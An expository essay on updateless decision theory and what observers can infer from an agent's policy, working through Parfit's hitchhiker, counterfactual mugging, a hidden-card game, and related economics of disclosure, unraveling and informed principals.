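# Updateless Decision Theory and the Inference from an Agent's Policy to Its Motive

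## Choosing a policy in advance, and what others can infer from it

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent decides in advance how it will act in each situation it might meet, then keeps to that choice whatever it learns. People sometimes do this without any theory. A person may refuse to answer a certain question whether she is guilty or innocent, so the questioner cannot tell from her refusal which she is. He can still ask why she would adopt that rule. She may value her privacy, or she may have expected to have something to hide. If he settles on one of these explanations, he has formed a view of what she wants, and he can infer from it what she has probably done.

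The subject lies between decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose, and game theory, the study of agents who reason about one another. The *observer* is the party who reasons about the agent and acts on the conclusion. The *state* is the fact the observer wants to know, which in the example is whether the person is guilty. A *motive* is what the agent wants or has at stake, which explains why she prefers one way of acting to another. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing she might observe. The person in the example knows whether she is guilty and can either answer or refuse, so she has four possible policies: always answer, always refuse, answer only if innocent, and answer only if guilty.

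To compare policies the agent needs a *prior*, meaning the probabilities she gives to the possible states before she observes anything that bears on them. She also needs a utility for each outcome, a number for how much she values it. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these utilities, weighted by the prior:

EU(policy) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the policy in that state)

The *vantage point* is the state of knowledge from which the agent makes this comparison. She is *updateless* if she chooses the policy that looks best from a vantage point before the observations and keeps to it after them. Her choice can still depend on anything she already knew at the vantage point. Someone who adopts a rule of silence at eighteen, having committed no offence, chooses from a different vantage point than someone who adopts the same rule the morning after committing a burglary. An observer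 who knows when each of them adopted the rule may suspect that the second did so to hide her guilt.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example of why such a policy can benefit an agent is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2022), a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI alignment research, describes a traveller dying of thirst in a desert when a driver pulls up. Both are entirely selfish, and the driver reads faces extremely well. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 once they arrive.

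*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a LessWrong post by AlephNeil, assigns 10 to reaching town, minus 1 to paying, and 0 to staying in the desert. Once in town, the traveller has already been rescued, so keeping the money gets her 10 instead of 9. But if she is the kind of person who will reason this way on arrival, the driver sees it in her face beforehand and leaves without her, and she gets 0. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets 9, and only a traveller who deceives the driver gets 10.

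The driver responds to the traveller's *disposition*, which is what she would do in various circumstances, whether or not they arise. A traveller who stays in the desert never cheats anyone, but she is left there because she would have cheated the driver once rescued.

Paying can be the better policy even if the driver sometimes misreads travellers. If he reads both payers and non-payers correctly with probability q, a payer can expect 9q and a non-payer 10(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q exceeds 10/19, or about 53 per cent. According to the Alignment Forum page, a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough to create the problem for anyone who values a real shift in her chance of survival above the fare. But he must have some ability to read her. A traveller whose face reveals nothing gains nothing from resolving to pay, and loses $100 if the driver takes her anyway.

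### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker has already had her ride when she is asked to pay. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent who is asked to pay without having received anything. Omega, a being that predicts people's decisions correctly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

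Seen from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. Seen from after the toss, paying means giving up $100 for the sake of a prize that she knows she will never get. Nesov noted that an agent who had known of the game beforehand could have bound herself, for instance by a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 if she fails to pay. He built the problem to exclude this, so that only the agent's own way of reasoning stands between Omega and her money.

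The figure of $4,950 depends on the prior. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who is just as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. In advance, a policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so refusing becomes the better policy once p passes roughly one third. Others replied that Omega's existence is a given in the problem, while nobody has reason to expect No-mega. Another commenter objected that if the agent may start from the knowledge that Omega has turned up, she may also start from the knowledge that the coin fell tails, in which case paying is a plain loss. The argument for paying therefore depends on what the agent is assumed to know when she chooses her policy, and the story of Omega does not by itself settle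 what that should be.

### Dai's rule and its rivals

Wei Dai turned this kind of calculation into a general rule. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision as output. For each possible output, the program works out what would happen across all the worlds the agent cares about if it returned that output on that input. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets a world's probability to zero on the grounds that the input does not fit that world. So in Nesov's problem, the heads world still affects the decision after the coin lands tails, because what happens in that world depends on what the program would do on tails.

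The Alignment Forum's entry on *updateless decision theory* (UDT) gives the shorter definition now in general use. Under this definition, the optimal agent is the one with the best policy (mapping from observations to actions), as estimated by its prior beliefs.

Choosing the whole mapping at once was a later correction by Dai. His first version chose an output for each input separately, and such a program can fail to coordinate with itself. The same Alignment Forum entry gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that expects its counterpart to take $10 will take $10 too. An agent that picks the whole mapping takes $20 on both sides of the coin. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision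 Theory*, wrote out the corrected rule. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the worlds the program cares about, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability that this history would come about if the program implemented f. The program finds the f with the highest total before it looks at any input. After that it only has to look up the output that f assigns to the input it gets. The hard part is M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition" and left open. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reported that nobody yet had a fully satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than what it does return.

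Despite its name, an updateless agent may act differently on different observations. In Dai's example, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. The best policy gives red a probability of one half on the first draw and four ninths after a red ball has been drawn, as ordinary Bayesian learning would. UDT departs from ordinary learning mainly when something depends on what the agent would do in a situation other than the one it is in. An updateless agent that behaves identically in every state therefore does so because identical behaviour scored best when it evaluated policies in advance, and an observer may reasonably wonder why it scored best.

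Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, given what she now knows. Once the coin has landed tails, paying Omega would only lose her $100, so she refuses. Under Dai's rule, she would instead judge her policy by what she knew before the toss.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out, given what she now knows. Paying would be good news for someone who had not yet seen the coin, but she has seen it, so she refuses, whereas an agent following UDT pays.

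Causal and evidential agents would both often like to commit themselves in advance. In the mugging, as the Alignment Forum entry explains, a causal agent will commit to paying if she can do so before Omega scans her, because her commitment then affects the scan. After the scan she declines, even if she has not yet seen how the coin landed. An evidential agent will still commit after the scan, as long as she has not seen the coin.

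In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli calculated how much an agent loses without such a commitment in a related problem, Transparent Newcomb. The agent faces two see-through boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, expected her to take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes and can expect $11,000. An agent who has committed herself to leaving the $1,000 when she sees the $1 million can expect $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who had no chance to commit herself can expect the same amount if she acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act.

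Critics deny that this settles what is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presents the opposing view that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. On this view, some predictors reward irrational people. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the act or the disposition behind it. An observer who wants to know what policy an agent has, and why, mostly doesn't need to resolve that disagreement.

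### Reasons for acting updatelessly

People have different reasons for behaving updatelessly, and the reason affects the cases in which they will do so. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) begins with an agent who holds some ordinary decision theory, notices that she will later act against her present wishes, and resolves, once and for all, to act as she would have wanted to commit herself at the time of the resolution. This gives her no reason to pay an Omega who turned up before she made the resolution. If Omega made its prediction before the resolution but turns up after it, whether she pays depends on her original decision theory. An agent who started with causal decision theory refuses, because her resolution cannot have caused the prediction, but one who started with evidential decision theory may still pay, because her resolution is evidence of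 what Omega predicted.

Another agent pays because she cares what happens in worlds other than her own. The $10,000 in the heads world matters to her even though she is in the tails world. She doesn't need to have resolved earlier to pay, but her reason fails if Omega bets on a digit of π instead of a coin. Once she knows the digit, the world in which she would have won is impossible, and it is strange to care about impossible worlds.

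An agent may also pay because she suspects that she is the simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case her payment earns the real agent $10,000. *Disentangling four motivations* treats this motivation as simple in outline but messy in detail, partly because a coarse simulation that uses little compute might decide differently from the complicated agent it models. Others adopt UDT because they find something unacceptable in each of its rivals. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the agent who pays as cooperating with her past self, and treats this as a consideration separate from decision theory proper.

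These reasons have roughly the same limit. A resolution cannot justify ignoring anything the agent knew when she made it, and *Disentangling four motivations* finds no compelling case for being updateless about logical facts known from the start. Because several reasons could lead an agent to pay Omega, an observer cannot tell from a single payment which one moved her. If he knew, he could predict conduct that the payment leaves open, such as whether she would pay a predictor that had made its prediction before she adopted her policy.

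### Whose evidence?

*Evidence-equivalent worlds* are possible worlds that a given party cannot tell apart using the evidence it has, so the term is ambiguous unless we specify the party.

AlephNeil drew decision problems as trees and put a box around all the points at which the player sees the same data. The player's strategy has to be the same throughout a box, because nothing she sees could make her vary it. For example, a driver who comes to one of two identical junctions and cannot remember whether he has already passed the other must follow the same rule at both.

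A person who refuses to answer knows whether she is guilty, while the questioner has to infer it from the evidence. Guilt and innocence look the same to the questioner only because she has chosen to act the same way in both cases. A card player who makes the same move whatever she holds is in the same position. The agent can reveal the difference at any moment by acting differently. A witness or a fingerprint can also reveal it, since her policy governs only her own behaviour and not other sources of evidence.

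Discussions of UDT tend to conflate how an agent chooses a policy with what others can infer from it, and the theory makes this easy to do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless agent as acting, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it was really observing an event or only appearing in someone's prediction of how it would respond. AlephNeil goes further and argues that, for the purposes of decision theory, one can replace Omega's prediction with a second copy of the player in the same box. Treating two worlds as one in this way may be a good way to find the best policy, but it does not make them indistinguishable to anyone else. Whether an observer can tell them apart depends on what the observer sees.

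### From policy to motive, and from motive to conduct

What an act reveals depends on how much more likely it is in one state than in another. The *likelihood ratio* is

P(act | state A) / P(act | state B)

and an observer who learns of the act should multiply his odds on A against B by it. Take an employer who asks applicants whether they have ever been dismissed from a job, and who thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that a given applicant has. If dismissed applicants decline to answer nine times in ten, and the others three times in ten, the ratio is 3. When an applicant declines, the odds go to 3 to 4, and the probability of a dismissal rises from 20 to about 43 per cent. If instead both groups always decline, the ratio is 1 and the employer is left where he started.

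Game theorists say that agents with different private facts or motives are *pooling* when they behave alike, so that their behaviour does not tell them apart, and *separating* when they behave differently. The same behaviour can pool agents over their private facts and separate them by motive. Suppose that applicants who care a good deal about privacy decline the employer's question whatever their record, and that everybody else answers it. The private applicants are pooling over the state, since they decline whether or not they have been dismissed. The applicants as a whole are separating by motive, since every refusal identifies someone who cares about privacy. An act that is equally likely in two states is no evidence about which state holds, but it can still be excellent evidence about the motive.

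Whether the employer can infer the applicant's record from her motive depends on how common that motive is among people who have been dismissed and people who haven't. If dismissed people are no more private than others, he has learned something about her character but not about her past. If they are more private, a refusal is more likely from a dismissed applicant, even though no individual applicant varies her behaviour with her record. The ratio of 1 held within the group who had adopted the rule, but the employer doesn't know in advance who they are, so he has to use the ratio across everyone he might be interviewing.

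His reasoning therefore has two steps, which can fail separately. He first asks why someone would have this policy, and infers a motive. This inference is unreliable when many different motives would lead to the same policy. He then asks what someone with that motive has probably done or will probably do. This second inference is unreliable when the motive is about as common among people who did the thing as among people who did not. An agent who keeps strictly to her policy ensures that her act does not vary with the state, but neither step relies on such variation.

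What others infer from an agent's policy can also work in her favor, and it can concern what she will do later. Suppose a driver hears that a stranded traveller once gave Omega $100 after the coin came down tails. He has then learned something about her motives. If she paid because of a standing resolution to do what she would have wished to commit herself to, he can expect her to pay for the ride. If she paid because she suspected that she was a simulation, he should be less sure that she will.

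## The hidden card: how a policy keeps a secret

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a simple card game in which we can calculate exactly what an agent gains by acting the same way in every state. Alice draws a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice always loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be as low as possible whichever card she holds. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he sits in the next room and can't see her face. They play only once.

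Bob does best by being honest. If he believes that the card is High with probability b and states p, he can expect to lose

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

which is smallest when p equals b. For example, if he thinks the two cards equally likely, he can expect to lose 25 cents by saying one half and 34 cents by saying one fifth. A rule under which a forecaster does best by stating his real belief is called a *proper scoring rule*. Because of it, Alice can take whatever Bob says as his actual opinion.

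### Why silence comes to mean High

Suppose Alice decides what to do only after seeing that her card is Low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, she loses p², which is never negative. Showing the card is therefore at least as good as hiding it, whatever Bob would infer from a hidden card, and an Alice who reasons from what she now knows will show it.

Bob can work this out from the next room. If she shows no card, he concludes that it is high and says 1, and she loses a dollar. This kind of Alice cannot protect herself when she draws High, because Bob will know her card whether or not she shows it. Each card comes up half the time, so she loses 50 cents on average.

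If Alice never shows a card, its absence is equally likely with High and with Low. Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. She has four policies in all:

| Alice's policy | Loss if High | Loss if Low | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only Low | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |
| Show only High | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |
| Always show | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |

The last three policies cost the same because each leaves Bob certain of the card. Showing a low card sometimes doesn't help either. If Alice shows half of her low cards, two thirds of the cards she hides are High. She then loses about 44 cents each time she hides a card, which happens three quarters of the time, so her average loss is 33 cents.

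Causal and evidential agents both show a low card once they have seen it, because showing it reduces their loss to zero. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, Alice would want to commit visibly before the game to not showing it. If Alice follows UDT, she keeps the card hidden without that commitment.

### What the secret is worth

Now let the chance of drawing High be q, and suppose that Bob knows it. An Alice who shows her low cards loses a dollar with probability q, so her expected loss is q dollars. If she never shows a card, Bob says q and she loses q² dollars. Her policy of silence therefore saves her

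q − q² = q(1 − q)

This is largest, at 25 cents, when q is one half. It is only 9 cents when q is 0.9 or 0.1. If the deck is mostly high cards, Bob already strongly suspects a high card, and if it is mostly low cards, Alice seldom has a high card to hide.

Alice saves at Bob's expense. If he always learns the card, he loses nothing. If he never learns it, he says q every time and loses q(1 − q) on average, which is the amount Alice saves.

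The reason silence is best lies in the shape of Alice's losses. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a *sender* who decides in advance how much a *receiver* will learn. Whatever the sender decides, a receiver who reasons correctly has beliefs that average out to her prior. So Bob's p averages q under all of Alice's policies, and all she can affect is how far it strays from q on particular occasions. Her expected loss is

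E(p²) = q² + Var(p)

where Var(p), the variance, measures how widely p is spread around q. She keeps the variance at zero by never giving Bob a reason to change his mind. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that revealing nothing is the only optimal policy when the sender's payoff is strictly concave in the receiver's belief, as Alice's payoff of −p² is.

With other payoffs she might choose differently. If she lost p dollars instead of p², her expected loss would be q under every policy, and secrecy would gain her nothing. If she lost the square root of p, she would do best to let Bob learn every card.

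Sometimes the sender does best to reveal only part of the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who starts with a 30 per cent probability of guilt and convicts if that probability reaches one half. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result. If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge never convicts, and if it reveals everything, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when he is innocent. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of the time. Choosing a policy in advance leads Alice to stay silent because of what she stands to lose, but it would lead the prosecutor to reveal part of the information.

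### The same structure as counterfactual mugging

Demski and Garrabrant call the card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 after a coin has landed tails. Drawing Low corresponds to tails. By staying silent, Alice gives up 25 cents that she could have kept by showing the card. Had she drawn High, the same policy would have cut her loss from a dollar to 25 cents. Seen from before the draw, silence is worth

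0.5 × (−25¢) + 0.5 × 75¢ = 25¢

more than showing low cards. To reach this figure Alice has to consider what Demski and Garrabrant call an *observation counterfactual*, meaning what the world would be like if she had observed something different.

If Alice has drawn Low, she will never get the 75 cents. She isn't protecting her reputation for later rounds either, because there aren't any. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* separates problems in which an updateless agent does better in her actual situation, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, from problems in which the benefit goes to her other possible selves. The card game is the second kind. Anyone who thinks it irrational to pay Omega after seeing tails has the same reason to think that Alice should show a low card. But they must then accept that if Alice follows their advice, she can't keep a high card secret from Bob.

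The game has no strange offer from Omega, and Bob only needs a good understanding of how Alice reasons, not a supernatural power of prediction. According to the wiki entry, Garrabrant, who posted the game in 2018, preferred it to the original because Omega seems to be trying to trick the agent. In the card game, Alice creates the problem for herself by wanting to keep a secret.

### What the result assumes

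Alice's silence hides her card at a cost of only q² if:

- Bob can work out her policy.
- Bob knows the chance of a high card in the deck.
- Bob knows what she wants.
- Alice chooses her policy before she knows anything that Bob does not.

If Bob can't work out Alice's policy, she may lose money by staying silent and get nothing in return. Suppose the deck is even and Bob thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she shows low cards. When she shows no card, he says the chance of a high card is two thirds, and if she never shows, she loses 44 cents every time. If he is certain that she shows low cards, she loses a full dollar every time and would have done better to behave as he expected. Her policy helps her only if Bob's estimate depends on it, just as the hitchhiker's resolution to pay helps only if the driver can read her face. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly assume that the receiver observes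 which rule the sender has chosen.

Bob needs to know the deck because he starts from q when he sees no card. If Alice alone knew the deck, her choice of policy might tell him something about q.

Knowing what Alice wants helps Bob work out her policy. For instance, if she wanted to look High and decided only after seeing her card, she would show a high card and hide a low one, so a hidden card would mean Low. If Bob didn't know which way she wanted to move his estimate, he would have trouble interpreting a hidden card.

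The timing of Alice's choice matters even if her conduct stays the same. Suppose she looks at her card, then decides on a rule of never showing any card and announces it. She would adopt this rule only if she had drawn High, since with Low she would do better to show the card. Bob can therefore infer from the announcement that she has High. If she had adopted the rule before the draw, he could not have inferred anything about her card from it.

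Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their sender with the senders in earlier models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Those senders must tell the truth but may leave things out, and they cannot commit in advance. In such models secrecy tends to break down through *unraveling*. With a deck of many ranks, the holder of the lowest card shows it, so Bob raises his estimate of any card that stays hidden. The holder of the next lowest then has a reason to show hers, and so on up the deck until hardly anyone gains by hiding a card. Alice's deck has only two ranks, so the process ends after one step.

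If Alice can't commit herself, she could still keep the secret by leaving her card face down, provided Bob knows that she hasn't looked at it. She would lose q on average by turning it over for both of them to see, but only q² by leaving it face down, so she has no reason to turn it over. She would be tempted to show the card only once she knew that it was Low.

Demski and Garrabrant note that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. That is easy with two cards, but a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so her earlier self may not have known enough to make all of her decisions in advance.

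Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested in the laboratory whether people use a power to commit themselves. The senders' messages were either verifiable, like a card that Alice can show or withhold but cannot forge, or unverifiable. Fréchette and colleagues explain that, in theory, senders with more power to commit should convey less information if their messages are verifiable, and more if they are not. The subjects broadly followed this pattern, but some senders showed what the economists call commitment blindness and conveyed more than predicted when their messages were verifiable. The experiment was not Alice's game, but it suggests that some people in her position would show low cards even if they could bind themselves not to, so withholding a card would reveal that it was high.

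### A motive that Bob already knows

Alice's policy does not hide her motive, and she has no need to hide it. Economists say that a sender has *transparent motives* when her preferences do not depend on the state. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) applies the term to the prosecutor. It also fits Alice, because she loses p² whichever card she holds.

Suppose Bob asks himself why she never shows a card. He can answer correctly that she wants to look Low. But when he goes on to ask what someone with that motive is likely to be holding, he gets no further, because she has the motive with either card:

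P(wants to look Low | High) / P(wants to look Low | Low) = 1

His odds on High are therefore still the odds of drawing High from the deck. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is in a similar position. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions, and she still convicts twice as often as she would if she always learned the truth.

An observer who did not know Alice's motive could learn something about it from her policy. If she shared Bob's interest in an accurate estimate, she would show him every card, so a policy of never showing rules that motive out. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* develops such a test formally for an analyst who has records of what the receiver chose in each state. Some records are consistent with a sender who shares the receiver's preferences, but not with an optimal policy of a sender with transparent motives. Learning Alice's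 motive from her policy would still not help the observer work out her card, because she draws it at random regardless of her motive.

Alice's motive could reveal the card if it depended on the card. Suppose she lost p² dollars only when the card was High. Before the draw she would still choose never to show it, and her silence would still tell Bob nothing. But if he overheard her after the draw, worrying about what he was going to say, he would know that she had drawn High. In the original game, she has the same reason to worry with either card, so her worry would not tell him which one she had drawn.

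## The hidden deck: how the choice of policy reveals what lies behind it

In the original card game, Alice and Bob both know the deck, so Bob learns nothing about it from her policy of never showing a card. Suppose instead that only Alice looks through the deck before the game. She must then choose between two policies, "always show" and "never show", and Bob sees which one she chooses. She then draws a card and follows the policy. As before, she loses p² dollars when Bob says p, and he does best to state his honest estimate. This variant comes from no published source, and its figures are worked out here from the payoffs of the original game.

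Let q be the chance of a high card in Alice's deck. If she always shows her card, she expects to lose q dollars. If she never shows it, she loses m² dollars, where m is the chance of a high card that Bob infers from her choice never to show. Always showing therefore costs her more when her deck has a larger share of high cards, while never showing costs the same whatever the deck.

### Two decks

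Suppose that Alice has either a deck with a 10 per cent chance of High or one with a 90 per cent chance, and that Bob thinks the two equally likely. If she stays silent with either deck, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents. With the 90 per cent deck she prefers silence, since showing would cost her 90 cents on average. But with the 10 per cent deck showing would cost her only 10 cents on average, so she shows.

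Bob can work this out, so he takes silence to mean the 90 per cent deck. He says 0.9, and the silent Alice loses 81 cents. She still prefers this to losing 90 cents by showing, and the Alice with the 10 per cent deck has no reason to go back to silence. Alice's average loss is now

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.455

dollars, compared with 0.25 if she had stayed silent with both decks. Bob gains what she loses, as his own average loss falls from 25 cents to 4.5.

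The silent Alice still acts in the same way whichever card she draws. If Bob knew her deck, her silence would tell him nothing more about the card. But he doesn't know it, so he has to consider every Alice he might be facing. Nine tenths of all high cards come from the 90 per cent deck, and only one tenth of all low cards do. The likelihood ratio is therefore

P(never shows | High) / P(never shows | Low) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

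and his odds on High go from even to 9 to 1. He reaches this figure before Alice has even drawn her card. He asks why she would choose silence, answers that she must expect a high card, and concludes that she will probably get one.

Decks that are closer together can give a different result. With decks of 30 and 70 per cent, Alice loses 25 cents if she stays silent with both. Showing would cost her 30 cents even with the lower deck, so she has no reason to show. But if Bob expects silence only when Alice has the 70 per cent deck, silence costs her 49 cents, and she does better to show with the 30 per cent deck. Both outcomes are stable, and Bob's expectation determines which one occurs.

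| Chance of High in the two decks | Silence, if both are silent | Showing, with the lower deck | Silence, if only the higher deck is silent | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 25¢ | 10¢ | 81¢ | Separating |
| 30% and 70% | 25¢ | 30¢ | 49¢ | Either |
| 45% and 55% | 25¢ | 45¢ | 30¢ | Pooling |

Suppose the decks have probabilities a and 1 − a, with a below one half. Silence with both decks is stable when a is at least 0.25. Separation is stable when a is at most (1 − a)², which holds for a up to about 0.38. Both outcomes are therefore stable when a is between 0.25 and about 0.38.

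With decks of 30 and 70 per cent, Alice prefers pooling, whichever deck she has, because she loses 25 cents by pooling and 30 or 49 cents by separating. But if Bob expects separation, she can't achieve pooling by changing her own choice. If she stays silent with the 30 per cent deck, he assumes she has the 70 per cent deck and she loses 49 cents.

### Decks of every kind

Now suppose Alice's deck could have any chance of High from 0 to 1, all equally likely. If every Alice stays silent, Bob says one half and silence costs 25 cents, so any Alice whose chance of High is below 0.25 prefers to show. The average chance of High among those who stay silent then rises to 0.625, so silence now costs 39 cents. Those between 0.25 and 0.39 then show too, which raises the average again.

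To find where this stops, let t be the chance of High at which an Alice is indifferent between the two policies. Everyone below t shows and everyone above t stays silent. The silent decks are spread evenly between t and 1, so Bob says (1 + t)/2. An Alice at t loses t by showing and the square of Bob's estimate by staying silent, which gives

t = ((1 + t)/2)²

Multiplying out gives t² − 2t + 1 = 0, or (t − 1)² = 0, so the only solution is t = 1. At any lower value of t, silence costs the borderline Alice ((1 − t)/2)² more than showing does, so she shows, and then so does the next borderline Alice. This is the same unraveling as before, now applied to Alice's choice of policy. Only an Alice who is certain to draw High has nothing to gain by showing. The average loss is 50 cents, twice what it would have been if everyone had stayed silent.

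Complete unraveling depends on the decks near the top of the range. If the chance of High is spread evenly from 0 to only 0.9, the unraveling stops at about 0.47 and almost half of the Alices stay silent. This happens because Alice can leave the silent group only by showing her card, and she loses a lot if it turns out to be High.

Suppose instead that Alice could prove to Bob which deck she has without showing him the card. He would then say q, and she would lose only q². Whatever decks Bob thinks a silent Alice might have, she would gain by proving hers if it had the lowest q among them, because he would otherwise say the group's average, which is higher. Even staying silent with both the 30 and 70 per cent decks would fail, because with the 30 per cent deck she could cut her loss from 25 cents to 9 by proving which deck she has.

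### Sellers who say nothing

A seller who can prove the quality of his goods is in that last position. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says a box contains at least six, a buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty.

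In his proof, Grossman supposes that two sellers have goods of different quality but make the same statement, so buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers would offer a price between the values of the two goods. The seller of the better good would then earn more by stating its exact quality, so he would not have made the vaguer statement. Grossman stresses that buyers don't need to know how this seller has behaved in the past. They only have to ask what kind of seller would profit from saying so little.

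Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, obtained the same result for a salesman on commission who can withhold data about his product but cannot falsify them. The buyer takes the salesman's motive into account and assumes that any data he withholds are unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom had to set aside another equilibrium, in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. He thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise, useful information, so he required the buyer to act in his own interest on every report.

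Unraveling may be incomplete if the observer also has limits. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst he has heard.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a buyer who is unsure whether the seller knows the quality of the goods, because the seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. The paper finds that a seller with poor goods can then stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive.

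The same doubt would help an Alice with the 90 per cent deck. Suppose half the time Alice hasn't looked through her deck, and Bob can't tell whether she has. An Alice who hasn't looked expects to lose 50 cents by showing her cards, so she stays silent. An Alice who knows she has the 10 per cent deck still shows hers. Two thirds of the silent Alices therefore haven't looked, and the rest know they have the 90 per cent deck. Bob says about 0.63, and silence costs Alice 40 cents instead of 81.

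Grossman also examined sellers who cannot prove their quality but can offer a warranty. If buyers dislike risk, the most efficient contract compensates them fully when the product fails. A seller who instead offered a smaller warranty at a lower price would receive less for every item and pay out less for each one that failed, so he would gain from the change only if his goods failed often. A buyer can infer from the offer that they do, and turn it down. Sellers of every quality therefore offer the full warranty. The buyer can't tell from it how good the product is, but he doesn't need to know, because he gets the same benefit either way. This pooling survives because a better seller has nothing to gain by offering a different contract, whereas an Alice with the 10 per cent deck gains 15 cents by abandoning silence.

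### The informed principal

Economists call the party who sets the rules for an interaction the *principal*, and the rules a *mechanism*. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes the dilemma of a principal who has private information. To conceal it, she must choose the same mechanism whatever she knows, but what she knows may affect which mechanism she prefers. Similarly, Alice can hide her deck only by choosing to stay silent whichever deck she has, but with the 10 per cent deck she would rather show it.

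Myerson responded to this dilemma with a theory of *inscrutable* selection, in which the choice of mechanism conveys no information. Galperti (2012) explains in *Common Agency with Informed Principals* that, under Myerson's *inscrutability principle*, an analyst can assume, without ruling out any possible outcome, that the principal chooses the same mechanism whatever she knows. This is because she can combine several mechanisms into one. In *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) describe the combined mechanism as a "grand" mechanism that lets the principal choose among the others later.

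Alice could do this if she were free to write her own rule. Whichever deck she had, she could announce that she would show her card if she had the 10 per cent deck and hide it if she had the 90 per cent deck. Bob would learn nothing from the announcement, since she would make it in either case. He would learn her deck when she applied the rule, and she would still lose 45.5 cents on average. The principle therefore only lets an analyst move the disclosure of the principal's secret from the choice of the mechanism to its operation, and does not guarantee that she can keep the secret.

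It does not apply to every principal either. Galperti points out that it fails if she must leave all later decisions to the other party, because she then has no later chance to use what she knows. Alice is in much the same position when she can choose only "always show" or "never show", because that choice is the only thing she does that can depend on her deck. The principle also fails when several informed principals deal with the same agent, since what he learns from one principal's choice of mechanism may change how he behaves towards another.

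Even a common mechanism fails if the principal gives in to the temptation to abandon it. Myerson defined *neutral optima* as the smallest possible set of mechanisms that an informed principal would have no good reason to reject, and proved that they exist. Later economists have looked for tests that are easier to apply.

Mylovanov and Tröger study bad outcomes that persist only because others would interpret any departure pessimistically. They find it implausible that a principal would offer one mechanism if another would, under others' initial beliefs, make her better off whatever her private information. By this reasoning, Alice should stay silent with both decks when they are 30 and 70 per cent, because pooling is then better for her with either. It does not support silence when the decks are 10 and 90 per cent, because showing is better for her with the 10 per cent deck.

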